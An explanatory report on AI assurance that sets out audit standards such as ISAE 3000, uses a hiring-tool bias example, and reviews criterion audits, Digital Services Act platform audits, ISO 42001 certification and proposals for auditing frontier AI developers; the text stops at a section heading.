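# Assurance for Sociotechnical AI Systems and the Reach of Audit Standards

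## What assurance means and how a financial audit produces it

Assurance gives people grounds for confidence in a claim they cannot check for themselves. The practice developed around company accounts. Shareholders in nineteenth-century Britain owned firms they did not run and wanted someone other than the managers to examine the managers' figures. In 1844, an Act of Parliament required the directors of joint stock companies to give investors audited accounts. Accountants have since applied the method to other subjects, such as sustainability reports and compliance with the law, and governments, researchers and professional firms are now trying to extend it to artificial intelligence. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), used the accounting engagement as a guide to how AI assurance should work.

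Suppose a software vendor sells a hiring tool that scores job applicants and recommends some of them for interview. The vendor publishes a claim that, over the past calendar year, the tool recommended women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. By the vendor's figures, the tool recommended 30% of women and 36% of men, a ratio of 83%. Neither an employer thinking of buying the tool nor an applicant it did not recommend can see the logs behind those figures.

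People use several overlapping words for checking a claim like this. An evaluation is a measurement, made by running the tool on test applications or counting its past recommendations. An audit is an independent examination of something against stated expectations, ending in a conclusion that others can use. Accountants often keep the word for company accounts, while writers on AI use it more widely. In certification, as CDEI defines it, an independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has met an objective standard. Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI), which issues such certificates, uses the word more narrowly. Quoted in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), a conference report from a UK accountants' body, he applied "testing" to products and "certification" to organisations. His example was ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation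 manages AI, so a vendor could hold that certificate even if its 83% figure were wrong.

Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute told the same conference that AI assurance has no fixed definition. *Mind the Gap*, a paper on the challenges of assurance for AI, uses the term "assurance" to cover assessments, audits and certification.

The hiring tool is also part of a sociotechnical system, meaning the software and the people, organisations, rules and setting that determine its effects. One employer's recruiters may interview everyone the tool recommends, while another's may consider only the ten highest-scoring applicants. Women could do much worse at the second employer even though the software is identical. According to ICAEW, Szpruch advised that nobody can evaluate a system without knowing exactly how its owner will use it.

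### The accounting and engineering definitions

The main international standard for assurance on anything other than historical accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes auditing rules for accountants. It defines assurance as work in which a practitioner (the auditor) gathers enough good evidence to express a conclusion. That conclusion should raise other people's confidence in the result of measuring something against criteria.

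The tool's recommendations over the year are the "underlying subject matter", and the 83% that results from measuring them is the "subject matter information". In the usual kind of engagement, the auditor concludes whether the 83% is free from material misstatement.

Engineers define assurance by its product. The final draft of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim already holds or will hold in future. By a claim, the draft means a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a system's property, and on the uncertainty about that value, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. The vendor's claim would need rewriting to fit this definition. An engineer might say that for twelve months from the release of version 4, on English-language applications for warehouse jobs, with the default threshold,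 the ratio will stay at or above 80%, with no more than a 5% chance of falling below 80%.

Both definitions require a claim and evidence for it, but they differ over who has to be involved. In an accounting engagement, the auditor must be separate from the party responsible for the subject matter. Under the engineering definition, a developer working alone could assemble the grounds, often as an assurance case, a structured argument that links the claim to its evidence. Another difference is that an engineering claim may be about the future. An accountant can report on a forecast, but the opinion is that the company prepared it properly by the stated criteria, not that it will come true. When practitioners examine a process, such as a vendor's monthly bias checks, the IAASB says they give no conclusion about whether it will keep working.

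The ISO/IEC/IEEE engineering vocabulary leaves out assurance of a service that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, such as a hiring tool that a vendor hosts and updates for its customers.

The word "justified" in the engineering definition matters because confidence alone is easy to produce, and a badge on a website may be enough. CDEI distinguishes trust, which people either have or lack, from trustworthiness, which is whether a system deserves that trust. Trust in an untrustworthy system is misplaced. We can draw on both traditions and define assurance as grounds, usually supplied by an independent party, for justified confidence in a stated claim.

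### Who takes part

The IAASB name five roles in an engagement. One party may hold several.

| Role | Task | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the underlying subject matter | The vendor |
| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and produces the result | The vendor's analysts, who calculated the 83% |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms with the auditor | The vendor, or an employer who may buy the tool |
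| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and gives a conclusion | The audit firm |
| Intended users | Make decisions using the result | Employers, perhaps a regulator |

The practitioner cannot also be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The vendor may be an intended user but, in an ordinary engagement, not the only one. If a report will have many readers with different interests, the practitioner may limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant interests in common. Rejected applicants might then be able to read the report without being among its intended users.

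In the example, the vendor's analysts measured the ratio and the audit firm checks their work, which makes it an attestation engagement. If the audit firm calculated the ratio itself from the vendor's logs, it would be a direct engagement, and would remain one even if the vendor later signed a statement accepting responsibility for the number. The IAASB wrote the detailed requirements of ISAE 3000 for attestation engagements and let practitioners adapt them for direct ones. The difference matters to readers because in a direct engagement the auditor produces the figure, and perhaps nobody outside the audit firm has checked it.

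### Accepting the work

Much of the discipline in an audit comes before testing, because an auditor who accepts an unauditable claim will have nothing useful to report. The firm must have no reason to doubt its independence and must have, or be able to hire, people with the right skills. The subject matter must be identifiable, and different people must be able to measure it consistently. The auditor must also expect to get the evidence. If the vendor's proposed terms are so restrictive that the auditor could foresee being unable to give a conclusion, the auditor must refuse the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

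Then there are the criteria, the benchmarks for judging the subject matter. The IAASB call criteria suitable when they have five qualities:

- **Relevance:** the resulting information helps the intended users to decide something.
- **Completeness:** it omits no factor that could reasonably affect those decisions.
- **Reliability:** different practitioners, in similar circumstances, would get reasonably consistent results.
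- **Neutrality:** the information is free from bias.
- **Understandability:** the intended users can follow it.

"The tool treats applicants fairly" is not a suitable criterion, because vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify. The 80% ratio is better, but only once someone has written down who counts as an applicant. The written criteria must specify, for example, whether to count a person who gave up halfway through the form, or a recommendation that the employer never opened. Users also need to see these definitions to know what the 83% measures.

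Different sets of suitable criteria can still lead to different conclusions. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. A hiring tool could likewise pass a test of recommendation rates and fail a test of how often it overlooks qualified women. The auditor may generally presume that criteria are suitable if a law or a recognised expert body has set them. When a vendor has designed criteria for its own report, the auditor cannot presume this and has to consider whether they would mislead.

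The auditor should also ask what the client has left out. An engagement may properly cover one part of a larger subject, but the IAASB tells practitioners to consider whether information about that part will meet users' needs, and whether the organisation has less favourable results elsewhere that it is not reporting. If a vendor submits its warehouse product for audit but does not mention its management product, the auditor should ask whether the management product's results are less favourable.

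### Planning and materiality

Once the terms are agreed, the auditor decides what to test, when, and how much. Auditors normally discuss some of the plan with the vendor, but too much discussion makes the procedures predictable. A vendor that knows which month's logs the auditor will open can clean up those logs beforehand. An accounting firm would probably need statisticians for this job. It may rely on their work after assessing their competence and objectivity, but it remains solely responsible for the conclusion.

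Planning depends on materiality, the size or kind of error that would change a reader's decision. Suppose the vendor's analysts wrongly dropped unfinished applications from the count, and the correct rate for women is 28%, not 30%. The ratio falls from 83% to 78%, below the 80% line. The error is material because an employer who relied on the claim might well have chosen differently. An error that lowered the women's rate only to 29.5% would leave the ratio at 82%, and the claim would still hold.

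Whether an error is material depends on its size, but also on whether somebody made it on purpose and whether it involves a breach of the law. Because small errors can add up, auditors often plan their tests around a figure lower than the materiality threshold. Some cases call for professional judgement rather than calculation. The IAASB give the example of an organisation that complies with nine provisions of a law and breaks a tenth. Whether it has complied with the law "as a whole" depends partly on how serious the tenth provision is.

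### Evidence and scepticism

The auditor needs sufficient appropriate evidence. "Sufficient" refers to quantity and "appropriate" to quality, meaning relevance and reliability. A higher risk of error calls for more evidence, and better evidence reduces the amount needed, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, a thousand screenshots may still be inadequate if the vendor's sales team chose them.

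The procedures in ISAE 3000 are inspection, observation, confirmation, recalculation, re-performance, analytical procedures and inquiry. For the hiring tool, the auditor might recalculate the ratio from the raw logs, re-run the tool on a sample of old applications to see whether the scores match, and ask several employers to confirm how many recommendations they received. As a rule of thumb, the IAASB treats evidence as generally more reliable when it comes from outside the organisation rather than inside it, from direct observation rather than inference, and from a document written at the time rather than a later recollection. All of these rules have exceptions. For example, an outside source may know little or have an interest in the answer.

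The auditor also asks the vendor for a written statement that it has disclosed everything relevant. A refusal is itself evidence.

The auditor must read all this material with professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind, staying alert to signs of misstatement and assessing evidence critically. This duty is more limited than outsiders tend to think. An auditor may accept records as genuine unless there is reason to think otherwise, and does not have to start by assuming that the client is lying. But the auditor must still check, even if they believe the client is honest. If the vendor's logs show 4,000 recommendations and the employers' confirmations total 4,600, the auditor has to find out why, whatever the vendor's reputation. The auditor must weigh evidence both for and against the claim, and must keep records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection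 to the job understand what the team did and why.

### Levels of assurance and kinds of conclusion

The amount of work an auditor must do depends on the level of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion positively, for example, "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." Confidence is high but not absolute, because auditors test samples, controls have weaknesses, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

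Limited assurance involves less work and supports a weaker, negatively worded conclusion that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest a material misstatement. For the hiring tool, the auditor might question the analysts about their method and check the quarterly ratios for odd jumps, without rebuilding the figures from the logs or testing the vendor's controls. The IAASB let the level of assurance range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, so readers need the summary of the work to judge how much to rely on the conclusion. The report must also warn that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

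Limited assurance requires less work than reasonable assurance, but criteria that are unsuitable for one are unsuitable for the other. Materiality is also the same for both, because it depends on what users need to know. An auditor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

At either level, the auditor can reach one of four conclusions. An unmodified conclusion, known in financial auditing as a clean opinion, means that the auditor found no reason to object. Which of the other three applies depends on what went wrong and how widespread the problem is.

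| | Material but contained | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

In a qualified conclusion, the auditor accepts the claim "except for" a named matter. The vendor's figures might hold for every month but March, when a server failure destroyed the logs. In an adverse conclusion, the auditor rejects the claim, for example because the analysts miscounted all year and the true ratio was 60%. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no conclusion, perhaps because the vendor kept logs for only two of the twelve months. A disclaimer gives no assurance, though people sometimes read it as a mild pass.

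### The audit risk model

Auditors have a simple formula for deciding how hard to look. Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the accounts contain a material misstatement. It has three components. Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material error before anyone applies controls to it. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's own controls will fail to prevent or correct such an error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures will miss it. In the usual textbook form these multiply:

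audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The auditor can influence only the last one directly. So the auditor sets a target for audit risk, assesses the first two components, and solves for the third. Say the target is 5%, and the auditor puts inherent risk at 80%, because counting applicants is messy, and control risk at 50%, because the vendor reviews its figures but not very carefully. Then:

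0.05 = 0.80 × 0.50 × detection risk

detection risk = 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125, or 12.5%

The auditor must design tests with no more than a 12.5% chance of missing a material error. If the vendor had no working controls, control risk would be 100% and the permitted detection risk would drop to 6.25%, so the auditor would need larger samples or stronger tests.

Even with a 5% target, the share of clean conclusions that are wrong depends on whether clients correct the errors auditors find. Among 100 vendors with these same risks, 80 would publish a materially wrong figure if they had no controls or audit. Their own controls catch 40 of those errors, and the auditors catch 35 of the remaining 40 and miss five. If the 35 vendors correct their figures, all 100 receive clean conclusions and five of those are wrong. If the 35 refuse, the auditors modify those conclusions, and five of the other 65 are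 wrong, or nearly 8%.

The decimals suggest more precision than auditors have, and the 80% did not come from a dataset. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 200* (2025), the Australian version of the international standard on the aims of an audit, treats the assessment of these risks as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. Auditors may express the risks in percentages or in words, and using a mathematical model to plan the audit is optional. The definition of audit risk also excludes false alarms, in which an auditor concludes that correct accounts are misstated. The AUASB considers that risk ordinarily insignificant, but it could matter to a vendor that lost its customers over a mistaken adverse conclusion, and the formula does not account for that loss.

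### What a clean opinion leaves out

An audit of company accounts relies on two sets of standards. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) issues accounting standards, which tell companies how to prepare their accounts, such as when to record a sale or how to value a building. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues auditing standards, which tell auditors how to check the result. A hiring tool needs both kinds of rule, because someone has to decide how to count applicants and calculate the ratio, as well as how an auditor should test the calculation. Good auditing rules cannot make up for bad or missing rules on how to do the calculation.

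A clean opinion on accounts therefore covers only a company's report about itself, which is less than many readers suppose. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the auditor gives an opinion on whether managers prepared the accounts properly under the applicable accounting rules, but gives no assurance about the company's future viability or how well its managers run it. A badly run business can get a clean opinion every year if it reports its losses correctly.

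Auditors do, however, have to consider whether a company might collapse, although they do not promise that it won't. Companies normally prepare their accounts on the assumption that they will continue operating for the foreseeable future, and the IAASB's *ISA 570 (Revised), Going Concern* gives auditors responsibilities relating to that assumption, which affect what they report.

Auditors call the difference between what readers infer and what auditors conclude the expectation gap. The hiring tool's audit could easily create one. An employer who sees the words "independently audited" might assume the tool is fair, but the auditor concluded only that the vendor had correctly calculated an 83% ratio for last year, using published criteria. The engagement did not cover whether the tool picks good employees or how it treats disabled applicants.

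Part of the gap comes from auditors' assumptions about their readers. The IAASB allows auditors to assume, when judging materiality, that readers know the subject reasonably well, study the information with reasonable diligence and understand its uncertainties. A procurement team may fit that description, but a job applicant on a phone probably doesn't.

The IAASB has some rules to keep users from misunderstanding an auditor's report. Where a law dictates the report's wording, the auditor must consider whether users might misread the conclusion and whether extra explanation would help. If it would not, the auditor must turn down the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. An auditor also may not report by a symbol alone. If the vendor puts an audit badge on its website, the full written report must be readily available alongside it, for example through a link.

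## The case for applying professional assurance standards to AI

An auditor can already use ISAE 3000 to examine a hiring tool. Shea Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that people designing AI assurance should therefore adopt the assurance profession's existing rules instead of inventing new ones. Brown founded and runs BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits under ISAE 3000, and would gain if regulators and buyers agreed.

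Brown thinks the reasoning behind an audit applies to AI systems, while accepting the usual objection that they are dynamic and complex in ways that balance sheets are not. In an audit, someone makes a claim, an independent professional compares the evidence with agreed criteria, and other people rely on the resulting opinion. Vendors already call their systems "fair" or "safe", and buyers have no consistent way to check these claims.

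Accountants have spent decades working out how to keep auditors independent, what a report must contain and how a firm should control the quality of its own work, which the IAASB covers in a separate standard, ISQM 1. Brown argues that anyone who reopens these questions without reading the existing answers will waste time and may end up with weaker rules. Brown cites environmental auditing, cybersecurity assurance and sustainability reporting as precedents, all of which needed new methods before they matured.

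On this account, AI lacks criteria from recognised bodies. Company accounts have international accounting standards, and sustainability reports have the Global Reporting Initiative's standards. AI auditors mostly work with criteria developed for a single engagement, and have to judge for themselves whether those criteria are suitable.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, also looked to accounting. Its *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability, calls the financial system an "obvious referent" for AI assurance. It describes three American bodies that set and enforce accounting and auditing rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for company accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board writes the rules for audits of public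 companies, registers and inspects audit firms, and punishes misconduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees both.

NTIA collected ideas from public comments about what AI assurance could borrow from financial reporting. One was to create a similar oversight board to train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Another would require public companies that develop or use AI to assess their internal controls over AI risk each year, and an auditor to attest to the assessment. NTIA relied partly on a comment from PwC, an accounting firm with an obvious interest in the model, which described financial reporting as the "gold standard".

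NTIA's account also shows a weakness in Brown's argument. An AI auditor can start following ISAE 3000 at any time, but the inspections and penalties that financial auditors face come from laws Congress passed after the crash of 1929 and the collapse of Enron. Brown says practitioners should "ideally" work within a regulated profession, but for most AI audits that regulation would require new law.

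### Turning "fair" into a claim an auditor can test

Brown gives "The system is fair" as an example of a claim that cannot be audited. An auditor could instead test whether the system "produces demographically balanced selection rates within a defined tolerance", as measured by the criteria in a named standard.

Getting from the first claim to the second takes several decisions. For the hiring tool, someone must decide whether "selection" means a recommendation, an interview or a job offer. They must also choose which groups to compare, which data to use and how large a difference to tolerate. A common standard in American employment practice is that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

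Each decision can change the result. The vendor's 83% is the recommendation rate for all women divided by the rate for all men. Suppose that, within those totals, the tool recommended 38% of white men and 27% of Black women. The ratio of those two rates is 71%, so the tool meets an 80% tolerance for sex but misses it for sex and race combined.

Even with these decisions written down, the new claim covers much less than the old one. A tool that picked applicants at random would have nearly equal selection rates, and well-qualified applicants could still reasonably call it unfair.

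### The criterion audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) turned this approach into a procedure they call the criterion audit. All six authors, including Brown, worked for BABL AI, which had used the procedure in bias audits since 2022. They disclose this and acknowledge a business interest in wider use of audits.

A criterion audit is an independent external evaluation of an algorithmic system, against set criteria, to determine whether it meets the requirements of a law or standard. The criteria are conditions that the system must satisfy together. Each has to be specific enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can actually obtain. Lam and colleagues highlight four features:

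1. The criteria are standardised and public, so readers can see what the auditor tested.
2. The audit has a narrow aim, which is to measure compliance or provide assurance against a particular framework.
3. The auditors have standardised training and accreditation, and follow professional rules on ethics and quality.
4. The auditor publishes the results, at least in a restricted form that protects security and trade secrets.

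An auditor counts as independent if they have no contract with the company. An auditor the company pays for the audit, as is normal in finance, also counts if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

The auditor can work in two ways, which loosely follow the accountants' direct and attestation engagements. In direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests, with access to the model or to the people it affects. In indirect verification, the company tests its own system and the auditor judges the quality of that work. Lam and colleagues built their procedure around indirect verification, which costs less when a company has many systems and its own audit team, and which spares auditors from judging their own tests. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. If the hiring vendor had left some applications out of its logs, for example, an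 auditor who reviewed only the vendor's analysis might never learn of them.

The procedure has five steps. For the hiring tool, they might go like this:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor sends a questionnaire or interviews staff to learn how the tool works, who uses it and whether the vendor has tested it for bias.
2. **Documentation.** The vendor submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor asks for more where necessary and forms a preliminary opinion.
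3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, perhaps by reading internal messages or watching an analyst recalculate the 83%.
4. **Publication.** The auditor reports whether the tool met each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The vendor may see a draft first, but only to correct factual errors or material omissions.
5. **Certification.** The tool receives a certificate that states whether it passed or failed.

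### Criteria for New York's hiring-tool law

Lam and colleagues applied the procedure to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a bias audit of automated tools used in hiring and promotion. At a minimum, the audit must measure disparate impact, meaning how much less often a tool favours one group than another. They thought this figure would be unreliable without some knowledge of the organisation behind it, so they added two groups of criteria that the law does not mention.

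| Group | Criteria | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 8 | How it defined the tool, the data, the demographic groups and a favourable outcome, and how it calculated the ratios |
| Governance | 3 | That a named person or committee answers for bias risks, has defined duties and has carried them out |
| Risk assessment | 3 | That it has assessed the tool's risks, identified those related to bias and evaluated them properly |

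Under the first group's detailed sub-criteria, the company must justify its choice of dataset, disclose any settings that affect who gets selected and report the uncertainty in its ratios. It must also test whether the gap between groups could be due to chance, because the same ratio is weaker evidence of a real difference in a small sample. If the hiring tool had assessed only 200 women and 200 men, a gap between selection rates of 30% and 36% could easily be due to chance (z ≈ 1.3, where 1.96 is the usual threshold). With 2,000 of each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation (z ≈ 4.0).

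What auditors learn while assessing one group of criteria can change how they assess another. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a company's risk assessment notes that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. An auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the ratios. A tool might "select" equal shares of women and men but list the women on page three, and a ratio that ignored page order would not show the problem.

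The criteria do not set a minimum ratio, but the company must justify a group's disadvantage when its ratio falls below 0.8. In the earlier example, the vendor could meet this criterion despite the 71% ratio for Black women if the auditor accepted its explanation. The audit therefore gives assurance that the vendor analysed its tool properly, which is a weaker claim than Brown's that the rates stay within a tolerance. The criteria could hardly have set a limit, since the law has none and doesn't require a tool to pass its audit.

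Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a compliance audit can be only as good as the rule behind it. A vague rule makes the audit ineffective, and an overly rigid one turns it into a checklist. New York's law, for example, requires employers to publish ratios but not to reduce bias. They also note that the method depends on accreditation, training and enforcement bodies that do not yet fully exist, and that there is no agreed vocabulary for outcomes. A company could study the public criteria and game them, or shop for a lenient auditor. Lam and colleagues warn that weak audits may excuse the harms they were supposed to prevent.

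### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Brown's main evidence that ISAE 3000 works for algorithms comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, each month, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. Each must hire an independent auditor every year to assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether it complies with all its DSA obligations, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). The European Commission's detailed rules require the auditor to reach a conclusion on every obligation and then give an overall opinion.

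Brown says that the Commission modelled these rules on ISAE 3000 and that BABL AI was among those who lobbied for this. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit of the social network X by the accounting firm BDO, sets out the three possible outcomes.

| Overall opinion | When the auditor gives it |
|---|---|
| Positive | Every conclusion is positive |
| Positive with comments | At least one conclusion is positive with comments, and none is negative |
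| Negative | At least one conclusion is negative |

These labels don't match the four conclusions in ISAE 3000. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) concluded that YouTube had complied in all material respects except for some listed failures. This is a qualified conclusion, not an adverse one, but under the DSA it counts as negative.

Most overall opinions have been negative. In the first round, in 2024, auditors examined 19 services, and every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion, according to *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, an accounting firm that performs DSA audits itself. Snapchat's opinion was positive with comments, and Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only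 fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

Those totals make compliance look worse than the auditors found it. Across individual obligations, KPMG counted 79% of conclusions as positive, 15% as positive with comments and 6% as negative. But one failure is enough for a negative overall opinion. If a service had an independent 6% chance of failing each of 50 obligations, it would have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045).

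The results also don't rank services by how safe they are. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in the first round to the highest share of any service in the second, but few people would conclude that it had become the least safe service. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

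### What the auditors declined to conclude

X received a negative opinion in the second round because BDO could not assess ten provisions under investigation by the Commission, not because X had failed any obligation. BDO wrote that the overall result would otherwise have been "positive with comments". The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem but gave no overall opinion, so readers saw different results for similar gaps in the evidence.

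Of the 75 requirements BDO counted, 51 received a positive conclusion, with or without comments, and ten could not be assessed. For the other 14, X reported no relevant events, so BDO looked only at how X had designed its processes. One of these 14 is the rule on users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X reported no occurrences in ten months, a figure that may depend heavily on what counts as "frequently".

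Such gaps were also common in the first round. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, reasoning that the Commission might hold important evidence the auditors had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Auditors should disclaim a conclusion when they cannot get sufficient evidence, but Holznagel finds nothing in the law that lets them skip a provision because a regulator is investigating it. An independent opinion would also be most useful on the provisions under investigation.

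FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, did reach conclusions during an investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, advertising and other systems contributed to risks for society. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but failed to produce it. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that this was the only one of the 19 first-round audits with negative conclusions on the DSA's central duties to assess and reduce such risks. Four other services received disclaimers, and most of the rest got positive conclusions, often after the auditors checked that the right procedures and documents existed. X rejected FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the next round.

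Auditors also let the platforms interpret the law. EY made YouTube's management responsible for legal interpretations and for the benchmarks that put them into practice. Holznagel found that EY's criteria for Facebook were copied from the text of the law, with the company's own definitions added where it had any. For example, the law required Facebook to handle complaints in a "timely" way, which the company defined as within 72 hours. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), a study of four first-round audits, found that Meta's auditors took a user's stated age as reasonable certainty, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult.

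Brown acknowledges much of this, noting that the large firms could handle procedural questions but had few criteria for how algorithms behave and had to construct them from the law. The lack of criteria explains part of the record, but some of the weakness lies in how firms applied the standard. ISAE 3000 already forbids auditors to presume that a client's own criteria are suitable, and an auditor who applied that rule could have challenged Meta's definition. FTI developed at least one benchmark for X, using readability tests to decide whether its terms of service were in plain language. The disclaimers arose from missing evidence and fear of contradicting a regulator, which better criteria alone would not fix.

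The audits are weakest on the algorithms. EY gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. KPMG could not determine whether TikTok users' choices had properly altered their recommendations throughout the audit period, because it did not have evidence on every change to the system. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits. But YouTube's auditors reached a positive conclusion after saying they had validated its sorting of adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy", without publishing an accuracy figure. Four reports are a small sample, and the confidential versions may contain more detail. Still, if admitting to missing evidence leads to worse conclusions, auditors have an incentive not to admit it.

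The DSA shows that ISAE 3000 can support compulsory annual audits of large technology companies, but it offers little evidence that the standard can support conclusions about how an algorithm behaves, because the auditors mostly declined to give such conclusions.

Auditors can still be demanding under these rules. In the 2026 round, which companies were still publishing at the start of December, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected the company's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification. Many companies also discussed the risks of generative AI throughout their 2026 risk assessments. A more direct test of AI assurance is coming because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports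 that OpenAI had declared that number of users in the EU and must comply by the end of December.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A vendor might offer buyers a certificate instead of an audit of its tool. The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI. In September 2025, UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, announced that seven firms were close to gaining accreditation to issue these certificates, and 12 more had applications under way.

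UKAS assesses whether the certification firm is competent. To issue the certificate, the firm assesses the vendor's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk processes and records. Both leave testing the tool to the vendor.

Suppose the vendor reviews its tool for bias every month, keeps complete minutes and puts a named manager in charge. The reviews show that the tool recommends women at 60% of the rate for men, and the manager accepts the risk and records the reasons. If the vendor's procedures allow this, the vendor may have followed its management system perfectly. A buyer would learn from the certificate that someone is responsible for bias and that the vendor has a process for dealing with it, but would need other evidence to learn the ratio.

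Brown sees a role for both, with certification for the organisation and ISAE 3000 engagements for claims about particular systems. But the DSA audits followed ISAE 3000 and still dealt mostly with procedures. The standard lets an auditor examine either a process or a system's behaviour, so buyers need to check which claim was audited as well as which standard the report names.

### Criteria, variable outputs and competence

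Brown admits three gaps in ISAE 3000 as a framework for AI, the largest being the lack of suitable criteria. The right measure of bias depends on the use, the community and the law, and no one has standardised safety criteria for generative systems. Until recognised bodies issue criteria, each audit firm has to defend the criteria it uses. Legislators have run into the same problem. A Virginia law enacted in April 2026 ordered a study of whether independent organisations could verify AI models, including whether measurable indicators of risk exist.

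The second gap concerns systems whose outputs vary. Published accounts stay the same, but an AI hiring tool might score the same application differently from one run to the next. If repeated runs gave ratios between 78% and 84%, an auditor would have to decide whether the vendor's 83% was a material misstatement. Brown says the profession has no settled guidance on this, or on how many outputs make a sufficient sample.

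The third is competence. Auditors know how to plan an engagement, weigh evidence and write an opinion, but many cannot test a model, and many people who can test one have never learned to audit. Brown wants training that covers both skills and points to several early certificates for AI auditors, including one from BABL AI.

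## The case for graded audits of whole AI companies

The hiring vendor may not have built the model inside its tool. Many companies rent a general-purpose model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and write their own software around it. An auditor could check the vendor's 83% under ISAE 3000 without learning how the developer trained the model or who can alter it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit of a business like the vendor would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the developer.

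They define frontier AI auditing as a third party verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Frontier AI means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best performers on a broad set of tests. The proposal is mainly for companies that keep their models' weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

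The demand for private information is the biggest change from existing practice. In December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. The few who saw more usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence what these evaluators tested and published. Brundage and colleagues don't think developers could fix this by publishing everything, because some details would help attackers or competitors and others would mean little to non-experts.

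Some of the 48 authors have a stake in the idea. Three work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and others work for the testing company UL Solutions and for AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI. The paper states that its listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

Auditors would cover four categories of risk. Brundage and colleagues compared these with recent rules for developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

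| Risk | Example | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model to carry out a cyberattack | Partly included | Included |
| Unintended behaviour | An AI agent permanently deletes critical files | Partly included | Included |
| Information security | A thief copies a model's weights | Included | Included |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Not included | Partly included |

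They also checked the categories against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. The four categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. By design, the categories exclude slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they have handed over to AI. For the last category in the table, an auditor would have few public rules to test against and would depend more on the company's own promises.

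### Why auditing the model is not enough

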